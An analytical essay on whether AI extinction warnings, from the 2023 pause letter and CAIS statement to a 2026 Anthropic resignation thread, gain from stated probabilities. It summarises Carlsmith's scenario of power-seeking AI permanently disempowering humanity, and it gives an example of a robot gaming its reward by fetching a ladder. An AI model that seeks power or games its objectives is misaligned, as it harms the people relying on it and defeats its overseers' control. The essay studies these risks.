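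Rethink Priorities showed all its respondents the original sentence, which gave no probability, so its survey did not test whether a number would have helped. It could have tested this by randomly choosing half of them to see a version with a probability. With about 1,200 people in each group, the survey would probably have detected a difference in agreement of six percentage points or more.

The poll gives some idea of how people might have reacted to a figure, because it asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, and about 13% of people would have said exactly zero, but the median was 15% and the mean 26%. If the statement had included the AI researchers' median of 5%, that figure would have been well below the estimates of at least half of the public and well above those of the large group around 1%.

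These answers are not very reliable. In its April poll, Rethink Priorities had asked about extinction using a scale of words, and 66% of respondents chose "not at all likely". It had also asked about shorter periods (10 and 50 years), so the two sets of answers aren't directly comparable. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people had no settled estimate and that the answer format partly influenced their responses. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents may not fully understand the percentages they give.

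Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers to find out why a quarter of the public had disagreed with the statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 31.2% who disagreed this time. This group must have contained roughly 330 people, since two respondents made up 0.6% of it. Some gave more than one reason, and others gave none that fitted a theme.

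| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

None of the themes concerned the lack of a probability. The largest group objected to the ranking, and many of them to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others thought climate change was more pressing. Younger dissenters objected to the ranking more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%). Rethink Priorities concluded that comparing AI with other great dangers might provoke a backlash, although some who rejected the comparison might still support action on AI.

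Many of the dissenters were talking about likelihood. People who said AI would not cause extinction were in effect giving a probability close to zero, and they evidently thought the statement implied a higher one. A published estimate from experts might have changed some minds, or it might have given people a specific claim to reject. The "not yet" group objected to the timing. One of them remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. A date, or an explanation of why governments should prepare long before a danger arrives, would have been more useful to this person than a percentage.

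### Quotation and policy

Governments noticed both texts within days. At a White House briefing on 30 March, a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she replied that the administration's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, released the previous October, already addressed a number of the letter's concerns. She said that a "comprehensive process" was under way and that there was nothing else to announce.

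The reporter, Peter Doocy, then read from an article in which Yudkowsky had argued that a pause of six months was far too little. Yudkowsky wrote that under anything like current conditions, the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI was that everyone on Earth would die. "Most likely" is a much stronger claim about the odds than the pause letter's "can". Jean-Pierre laughed at Doocy's delivery and referred to the comprehensive process again. The stronger claim drew no more substantive a response than the weaker one, though a single exchange at a press briefing doesn't prove much, especially when the reporter was playing it for drama.

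The White House gave the extinction statement a similar answer on 31 May. In *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), John Kirby of the National Security Council said the administration was taking the matter "extremely seriously". He spoke of both promise and peril and mentioned an earlier meeting with technology executives, but announced no new measure. MeriTalk reported on the day the statement came out that the administration had already begun work that month on a national AI strategy and on rules for how federal agencies use AI.

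The British government made more use of the statement. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The government's policy at the time was still the light-touch, "pro-innovation" approach it had announced in March. Sunak had already discussed AI safety and regulation with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement appeared, as the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records. All three executives then signed the statement.

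The fullest official response came on 26 October, a week before the world's first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full and added some of what it had left out. He placed losing control of AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and said people did not need to lose sleep over it. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act when so many of the biggest developers were giving warnings.

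Sunak gave no figure either, saying only that the harm was unlikely but would be very large. In the same speech, the prime minister announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, on top of £100 million for an existing government taskforce, but declined to "rush to regulate". New spending and a new institution thus accompanied a warning without a number. It is harder to say whether the warning caused them, because the speech also drew on the government's own risk analysis, including an assessment by the intelligence services, which the government published that day.

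In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) also quoted the whole sentence in her *2023 State of the Union Address* and attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She then asked the European Parliament and member states to quickly adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement. She also called for an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and Sunak proposed a similar panel the following month. Because the panel proposals were newer than the AI Act, the statement is more likely to have influenced them, though neither leader said the idea came from it.

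The two organisations made larger claims about their own influence. The Center for AI Safety wrote that its statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the United States and Britain. It cited Sunak's tweet and Jean-Pierre's remark that America must mitigate AI's risks before it can seize the opportunities. These show that officials knew of the statement and felt they had to answer it, but not that they had changed their minds. The center also advised the British government on the scientific part of the Bletchley summit, which gave it a second route to influence that did not depend on the statement's content.

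The Future of Life Institute claimed that UNESCO had used the pause letter to urge member states to move faster on its ethics principles. A year later, Aguirre listed larger developments alongside growing public alarm. President Biden had signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on cooperation over AI safety, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. Aguirre did not credit the letter with these developments.

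The pause letter's central request, a six-month pause, was not met, and no government imposed a moratorium. Aguirre acknowledged that the companies had if anything sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure to train larger systems. A stated probability is unlikely to have changed this. The companies' leaders had publicly conceded the danger, but, as signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec, none of them could safely leave the race on their own. Knowing that the risk was 10% would not have solved that problem unless it also persuaded a government to stop them all.

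### What critics objected to

A recurring objection to both texts was that the warnings were hype. Critics said that talk of machines that could end civilisation advertised products that still make elementary mistakes. The Future of Life Institute replied that leading scientists considered human-level AI achievable, and that people could misuse existing systems whatever they were called. It cited a drug-design model that researchers had shown could generate new biochemical weapons. The institute based its argument on what AI can do and did not estimate the chance of a disaster.

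Others thought the warnings distracted from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. LeCun and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, saw talk of extinction as such a distraction. The Future of Life Institute answered that the two concerns were compatible and that it had supported laws against present harms, including the AI Act. The center had expected the objection and said in its press release that it was crucial to address the damage people were already suffering. A probability would not have settled this dispute, because someone can accept a 5% chance of extinction and still think campaigners should spend their limited time on present harms, such as biased systems refusing people loans.

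The extinction statement also didn't explain how extinction would happen. MeriTalk remarked that it offered "no specifics". One member of the public who disagreed with the statement didn't see why somebody couldn't just shut off the dangerous computer, and another asked how AI could wipe people out without a body. A bare number would probably have made this objection worse. A reader who can't picture how AI could kill everyone will want to know where a figure of 10% came from, and explaining that would have taken far more than the statement's 22 words.

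Critics also suspected the company signatories of self-interest. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were building the technology they called dangerous, and its frightening reputation might attract investors or help them shape regulation in their favour. Musk, the most famous name on the pause letter, announced a competing company, xAI, less than four months later. But Sunak treated the companies' involvement as a reason to believe the warning, since businesses don't usually tell the public that their own product might kill everyone. Aguirre complained that large technology companies went on to lobby aggressively against regulation, which doesn't fit well with the theory that they had signed to bring it about.

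Complaints about the missing probability were much rarer. The subject did not come up in the Future of Life Institute's answers to critics or in the reasons that dissenters gave Rethink Priorities. Both sources record what people brought up unprompted. This suggests that few people felt the lack of a number, but it doesn't prove that a number would have had no effect, because a reader who was unmoved by the statement for lack of one might not have known that this was the reason.

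The complaint did come up in an online discussion among people who follow AI risk closely. After another participant said that Schneier had backed away from the statement, one commenter argued that a survey asking the same notable people to list the risks and estimate the probability of each would have had more impact than a petition. Someone else objected that the statement stopped just short of acknowledging a "nontrivial probability" of extinction. Both were writing for an audience that already thought in probabilities. Elsewhere in the discussion, a participant who put p(doom) at 70% dismissed 10% as unreasonably low, and another replied that plenty of people were below that.

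## Were probabilities already circulating when the statements appeared?

The commenters who wanted a number in the extinction statement were used to discussing such numbers. If ordinary readers also had one in mind, the two statements are poor tests of whether a warning can have an effect without a probability. Someone who read "risk of extinction" and remembered hearing that experts put the risk at 10% had in effect read a warning with a number in it.

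In the spring of 2023, campaigners and journalists kept repeating that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim came from a real survey, but most people who repeated the claim misdescribed the survey.

### The survey behind the claim

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

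Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so some questions got far fewer than 738 answers. Three questions were about extinction or something close to it. The answer counts in the table come from two critiques of the claim, Nirit Weiss-Blatt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* in Techdirt and Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*.

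| Question: what is the probability of... | Answers | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, once machines outdo people at every task | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% | Under half |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same | 162 | 10% | 50% |

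The famous claim comes from the last row, where exactly half of the respondents (81 of 162) gave a probability of 10% or more. As in the 2023 survey, the narrower question about control had the higher median.

The same survey could have supported an optimistic headline. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one. A quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. Sundin counted 110 people who gave an extremely good outcome at least an even chance, compared with 50 who did so for an extremely bad one.

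### From the survey to the New York Times

AI Impacts published the results in August 2022 and returned to them on 8 March 2023 in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), which charted every respondent's answer to the general question. By then, better-known people were promoting the claim. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had founded the Center for Humane Technology to campaign against the harms of social media, were using it in a talk called "The AI Dilemma", which they gave in New York to more than a hundred leaders from the media, government, philanthropy and business.

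In an interview after the talk, the journalist Kara Swisher told Harris that the figure came from a single question, with about 150 responses, in a survey that had not been peer reviewed. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." Weeks later, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, Harris co-wrote an essay that opened with the same survey.

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* in the New York Times on 24 March, five days before the pause letter reached the press. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone. They reported that "over 700 top academics and researchers" had answered a survey, and that half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The probability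 appears only in these opening paragraphs. The rest of the essay is about AI's command of language and the danger this poses to culture and democracy.

Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, brought the essay a large readership. Fortune (2023) covered it the same day, and a columnist for the South African magazine Stuff (2023) repeated the figure and the plane analogy on 17 April. Charlie Warzel of the Atlantic was less impressed and called the essay "bananas", although a colleague, Anne Applebaum, shared it.

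AI Impacts kept a list of notable works that cited the survey. By 26 May, four days before the extinction statement, the list included nine press articles, five in the New York Times and one each in Bloomberg, Vox, the Economist and Politico.

The claim also became simpler and more alarming as people repeated it.

| Version | Who gave at least 10% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 81 of the 162 who answered | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, through failure to control AI |
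| New York Times essay | Half of "over 700" researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Harris's website | Half of AI researchers | Extinction, through failure to control AI |
| Tegmark in Time | Half of AI researchers | Extinction |
| Harris on Twitter | "50%" | "EVERYONE DIES" |

BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, left out the 10%. Almost anyone who thinks about the question could agree that AI "could" cause extinction, so readers learn very little from the claim without the 10%. Someone reading quickly might also mistake "half" for the probability of extinction, just as they might with the 61% in the Reuters poll.

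### What critics disputed and how Grace replied

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies AI, checked the claim in the weeks after the essay appeared and objected that only 81 people had estimated the probability at 10% or higher. Weiss-Blatt thought it was a stretch to present 81 people, some of them students, as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers, and wanted the New York Times and Time to print corrections. Weiss-Blatt also distrusted the organisers because AI Impacts took money from groups concerned about extinction and Katja Grace, who led the survey, considered it fairly likely that AI would destroy humanity. Sundin divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted and reported a response rate of 4%.

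Grace answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The counts were small because AI Impacts had shown each version of the question to a random group, and hardly anyone had skipped it. Grace gave detailed figures for the 2023 survey, in which an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Sundin therefore reached 4% by counting people who never saw the question as if they had refused to answer it.

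A random group of 162 is also large enough for a rough estimate. When half of such a group gives a particular answer, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the figure for everyone who took the survey was probably between 42% and 58%. The answers to the general question support this, since 48% of a much larger group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

It is harder to establish whether the people who took the survey resembled the 83% who didn't. In the most extreme case, if all the nonrespondents would have answered zero, the share of researchers giving a probability of 10% or more would fall from half to about 9%. Grace had good reasons to think the bias was much smaller than that. The invitations did not mention risk, and in 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations and found none that clearly changed the response rate. In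 2023, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of such machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else.

Some bias could remain because of who chooses to respond. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a later survey in the series because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys might therefore attract more junior people.

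Grace conceded that shortening the survey result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, because AI Impacts had asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. The essay kept the longer phrase, but its comparison to a plane crash that kills everyone on board still suggested extinction.

The critics were right to object to the "over 700" and to the choice of question. Harari and colleagues described the outcome in words close to those of the broader question, which had a median of 5%, but used the 10% from the question about control. "Half of the researchers who replied gave at least 5%" would have been accurate for all three questions. It would also have made the plane comparison less frightening, though probably few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

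For the two statements, how widely the 10% claim had spread matters more than whether it was accurate, because readers can remember a wrong number as easily as a right one. Corrections may even have helped spread it, since anyone who read Mitchell or Sundin learned the figure along with the reasons to doubt it.

### The estimate in the pause letter's footnote

Another probability appeared in one of the dozen works that the Future of Life Institute cited in the pause letter for its claim of "profound risks", *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021, in the version posted in 2022). Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 in a way that amounted to an existential catastrophe.

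Carlsmith broke the scenario into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
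| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

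The 80% in the second row, for example, applies only to futures in which such systems can be built, so the chance that both premises hold is 80% of 65%, or 52%. The final result rounds to 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. A change to one premise could account for the increase, since raising the 40% in the third row to 80% would double the result to just over 10%.

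Carlsmith warned readers to hold the figures "very lightly". People may be reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower number. They may also fail to properly imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. And Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to the original 5% to cover catastrophes that AI could cause without all six premises holding.

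Carlsmith gave numbers anyway, because they communicated a best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. Someone who thinks 5% is far too high can point to the premise they reject. The Future of Life Institute used the report to support the kind of phrase Carlsmith had wanted to improve on. The report's abstract contains both the 5% and the later revision, but readers of the letter would have had to look up one of twelve academic references to find them, and probably few of the people who saw the letter in the news did so.

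### What reporters printed in launch week

Five reports from the days when the two statements came out give an idea of what news readers saw. None gave a probability of extinction or of any other AI disaster, and none mentioned the 2022 survey. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt* covered the pause letter on 29 March. Roose in the New York Times, DW, and The Decoder's *Existential risk* covered the extinction statement on 30 May, as did the interview in NPR's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* on 31 May.

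Several reporters came close to discussing probabilities. DW noted that the statement did not say how severe its signatories thought the risks were, then described Bengio's ideas about how AI might come to act against human interests. NPR asked Scott Niekum, a computer scientist who had signed the statement, whether unregulated AI would mean the end of civilisation. Niekum answered with the example of a robot that earns a reward for every inch it gets off the ground and fetches a ladder instead of jumping. His example shows how an AI system can follow an instruction in the wrong way, but not how likely this is to end civilisation.

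The five reports are a small, non-random sample. Even if 40% of all launch-week reports had included a probability, five picked at random would all have lacked one about 8% of the time. Only one of the five covers the pause letter, so the evidence is especially weak there. BroBible quoted the letter close to Harris's claim about half of AI researchers, so some readers saw the two together. Still, reports evidently did not routinely include a probability, even at large news organisations whose reporters could easily have found one.

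### Who already had a number in mind

Many of the signatories used probabilities themselves. Harari and Harris both signed the pause letter after using the 10% figure in their essay, and Tegmark, whose institute published the letter, soon used it too. Several people who signed the extinction statement had estimates of their own. AI Impacts thanked Niekum by name as a participant in its 2022 survey. About three-quarters of respondents answered the survey's general question about the probability of an extremely bad outcome, so Niekum had probably been asked it less than a year before signing.

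The signatures therefore show that people with a probability in mind were willing to endorse warnings that didn't state one. They can't show that experts would have backed the warnings if nobody had ever estimated the risk, since some may have signed because they had thought about the odds and found them alarming.

Journalists are an intermediate case. The New York Times had published five pieces citing the survey before Roose reported on the extinction statement without mentioning the survey. The paper's editors didn't need a probability in the article to consider the warning front-page news. But months of reading about the survey could have made them more willing to take talk of extinction seriously, and the printed reports can't rule that out.

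The public had probably absorbed much less. In the June poll by Rethink Priorities, the most common answer was around 1%. If most Americans had remembered the claim, many should have given an answer near 10%. This is only indirect evidence, because people can hear an expert estimate and reject it. Rethink Priorities could have settled this by asking people whether they had heard the claim.

A later episode also suggests that the numbers had not spread far. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this for a communications blunder or marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing, although Hinton and Musk had already given comparable figures. Hubinger's employer and the short timeframe he gave made the remark more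 newsworthy than a survey of academics. But the public would have had less reason to be surprised if it had learned in 2023 that half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance of extinction.

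## Have later warnings with numbers spread further than those without?

Hubinger's figure caused surprise partly because most of the prominent warnings since 2023 had not included a probability. Some of those warnings drew a million views, and one drew more than a hundred million. A rough comparison of warnings with and without probabilities does not clearly favour either kind. The most widely seen warning began without a probability, but Hubinger added one 83 minutes later, so we can't know how far the warning would have spread without it.

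### Letters and resignations without a number

Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to the Fortune analysis *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, he posted a warning that "the world is in peril", which reached about 1 million views in 48 hours. Neither remark indicates how likely a disaster is. Leike could have included a probability, since he had accepted an interviewer's range of 10% to 90% the year before, but readers would not have learned much from a range that wide.

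In both posts, a safety researcher who left a leading AI company warned about where it was heading, yet Leike's post got about six times as many views as Sharma's had after two days. The presence or absence of a number can't explain that gap, so differences this large evidently arise for other reasons.

Groups also continued to publish warnings without probabilities. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed the call. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reported more than 1,100 signatories, while Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,300 in *Anthropic researcher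 resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, so the letter had better-placed signatories than almost any earlier warning.

Another prominent text of 2026 gave no probability of extinction, but it wasn't warning of a catastrophe, so it can't show whether such probabilities help. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It had over 7,000 signatures a week later, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). AI researchers use "misalignment" for systems that pursue the wrong goals, but the medallists meant a conflict between the technology industry and their own field, as Howlett (2026) explained in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel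 Prize' decry the AI invasion*. They feared that AI would produce true statements faster than people could understand them.

One claim in the declaration kept Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, from signing it. He agreed with much of the text, including that mathematics faced a crisis, but the declaration called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers replied that some mathematicians care most about understanding, others care most about solving problems, and the field benefits from having both. Signing would have meant telling a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. Vardi had signed the pause letter despite rejecting nearly every line, so people differ in how much they can disagree with a text and still sign it. A percentage would presumably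 have put off people like Gowers more than people like Vardi.

A second group of mathematicians did write about the danger to humanity. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, sent its president an *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*. It begins with their "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI", which describes how worried they are, not how likely they think a disaster is. It adds that none of them has significant involvement with AI companies. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained that people often dismiss such warnings as company hype, whereas mathematicians can judge the speed of progress independently. Even Terence Tao, who supported the letter and hosted Green's announcement, could not sign because of past work with the industry. Almost 200 researchers had signed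 by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026).

### How Coxon's thread acquired a number

By then Jacob Coxon's resignation had made extinction a leading news story. He announced his departure from Anthropic on 8 September in seven posts on X. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

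Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The second claim specifies the outcome (everyone dies), a deadline (about 2030) and whose belief it is. It lacks only the likelihood needed for a full probability estimate, and uses "could" instead, as the pause letter used "can".

The thread's opening posts contain no percentage, and neither do the passages that reporters quoted from the rest of it. One critic, the engineer Bryan Cantrill, later attributed the 10% figure to both Coxon and Hubinger, but the news reports that gave the figure attributed it only to Hubinger.

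Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, reposted Coxon's message and called it correct. He confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence safe.

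Reports disagree about when he wrote this. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* dated the reply to the following day, while Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* placed it on the same night. X's post IDs, which encode the time of posting, show that Coxon's first post went up at 5:04 p.m. Pacific time and Hubinger's reply at 6:27 p.m. the same day.

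Almost all the growth in views came later. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report, wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. This overstates the number of people, since one person can account for several views. Fortune (2026) gave a higher count on 10 September, and so did *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, on 13 September.

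| Time | Views of Coxon's post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September, 5:04 p.m. Pacific | Coxon posts | Post's identification number |
| 8 September, 6:27 p.m. Pacific | Hubinger replies with "more than 10%" | Post's identification number |
| Overnight | More than 100 million | Huamani |
| 9 September | More than 115 million | Axios |
| 10 September | More than 150 million | Fortune |
| 13 September | 169 million | paddo |

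Coxon's thread therefore circulated without a number for less than an hour and a half. None of these reports gives its view count when Hubinger replied. Coxon's own words probably explain most of the thread's success if it already had 20 million views and was growing quickly, but the reply may have been decisive if it had 200,000. Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it, but gave no view counts from before and after.

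It is also unclear how many people who saw the thread saw the figure. Hubinger's reply included Coxon's post, so anyone who read the reply could read both. Many others must have seen only Coxon's post, which X displayed without the reply.

### What the press and politicians repeated

Reporters could have led with "more than 10%", but none of ten headlines from the first few days contains a percentage. Nolan, The Next Web and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) all used Coxon's phrase about gambling. Axios based a headline on Hubinger's claim that AI could kill all humans but left out his estimate. The Associated Press and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) mentioned only the resignation and the reaction to it in their headlines. The ten are not a random sample, but they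 come from a wide range of outlets.

The number appeared more often in the articles themselves. At least five of the ten gave Hubinger's estimate in the text. Nolan also compared it with the results of the 2022 survey of AI researchers, which the five launch-week reports on the 2023 statements had left out. Huamani's story for the Associated Press, which supplies newsrooms around the world, mentioned neither Hubinger nor any percentage. According to Zeteo, Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN on the Wednesday night that today's models scared him less than the idea of AI making itself more intelligent. That remark explains how things might go wrong without estimating the odds.

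Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also replied to Coxon. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, that this could happen within a few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. His reply is closely comparable to Hubinger's because both worked for Anthropic and were backing the same colleague on the same subject, but only Hubinger gave a probability. Of seven reports on the episode, five cited Hubinger's reply, and three of those also cited Marks's.

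This is weak evidence that a number helps a warning get quoted. The two replies also differed in other ways, most importantly in Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, which reporters would have wanted to quote with or without a number. View counts for both replies would be a better test, but the seven reports don't provide them.

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg judged this response faster and more bipartisan than the response to any of the earlier warnings.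 Neither Lichtenberg nor Axios quoted a politician repeating the 10%. The politicians might have known the figure and found it alarming, but their public language was closer to Coxon's than to Hubinger's.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo. He then published a plan under which the company would keep building.

### The backlash against "more than 10%"

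Headline writers ignored the number, but several critics made it their main subject. Jake Gold, a software engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, wrote *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold 2026) six days after the reply. Gold argued that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic gives a figure of 10%, most people assume it is an expert estimate based on data. But nobody has observed AI causing an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists arguing about Covid-19 at least had earlier outbreaks to study. Gold wrote that "warning people does not require a made-up probability," and called it reasonable to explain to the public how AI could go wrong.

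Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called estimates of the probability of extinction from AI "a hunch with a percent sign". The odds of dying in a plane crash come from data on a century of flights, whereas an estimate of extinction from AI depends on the reputation of the person giving it. Shendruk did not think averaging many people's guesses helped. In a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants, individual answers on extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group, and the highest group median was 4.75%. She also argued that talk of doom distracts from present harms, and pointed to a public database that lists more than 1,600 incidents involving AI.

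In the same article, Hubinger's "within the next decade" became "by 2030", which shortened the timeframe by about six years. Shendruk may have confused it with Coxon's "by the end of the decade". The 10% claim of 2023 had lost its qualifications in a similar way, but Hubinger's wording changed in only eight days.

Gold and Shendruk are right that Hubinger had not measured anything, and a listener who thought he had would be badly misled. But Hubinger would have had no more evidence if he had left out the number. "AI could kill all humans" rests on the same judgement as "more than 10%" but leaves out how strongly he believes it. Someone who learns that Hubinger means one in ten, and not one in a million, knows more about his opinion, if not about AI. Whether the number does harm depends on how many listeners mistake an opinion for a measurement, and Gold assumed that most do.

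Other critics would have objected to the warning with or without a number. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) confessed that as a first-year student, he and some friends had told a packed computer lab that a virus was spreading through its machines. People panicked and lost work, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they admitted making it up. Cantrill thought AI researchers were abusing the public's trust in experts in much the same way. Coxon had mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons without explaining how either would kill everybody, and was not an expert in these subjects. Cantrill also doubted that intelligence alone could do so much in a physical world that people control.

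Cantrill used Hubinger's figure to calculate that a baby born that week had a greater than 10% chance of being killed by AI before reaching middle school. He meant this to show how outrageous the claim was, but a campaigner could have used the same sentence to warn people about AI.

The computer scientist Cal Newport was angrier about the companies' behaviour than about their estimates of the risk. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he objected that employees of an American company had said their product might kill everyone and then shown no interest in stopping. He doubted that AI systems built on language models could become superintelligent, but he thought that unsupervised agents with hacking tools were already dangerous enough, and that the companies could stop developing them with almost no loss of revenue. Newport could have written nearly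 the same article if Hubinger had said 1% or given no figure.

Commentators who defended the figure mostly did so on narrow grounds. The Next Web acknowledged that it was a personal estimate and that some researchers put the risk at practically zero, but considered it newsworthy because the person responsible for the work had stated it publicly under his own name. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing and estimating its probability was useless. Even so, he credited Hubinger with being clear about the outcome, since other people use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

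Axios pointed to a more substantial advantage of numbers, that people outside AI companies can compare them with risks they know. Inside a company, "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Harari and colleagues had used the plane comparison in 2023 for the same reason. The warning that AI "could kill all humans" can't be compared with an airline's safety record, because "could" doesn't distinguish a likely disaster from a very unlikely one.

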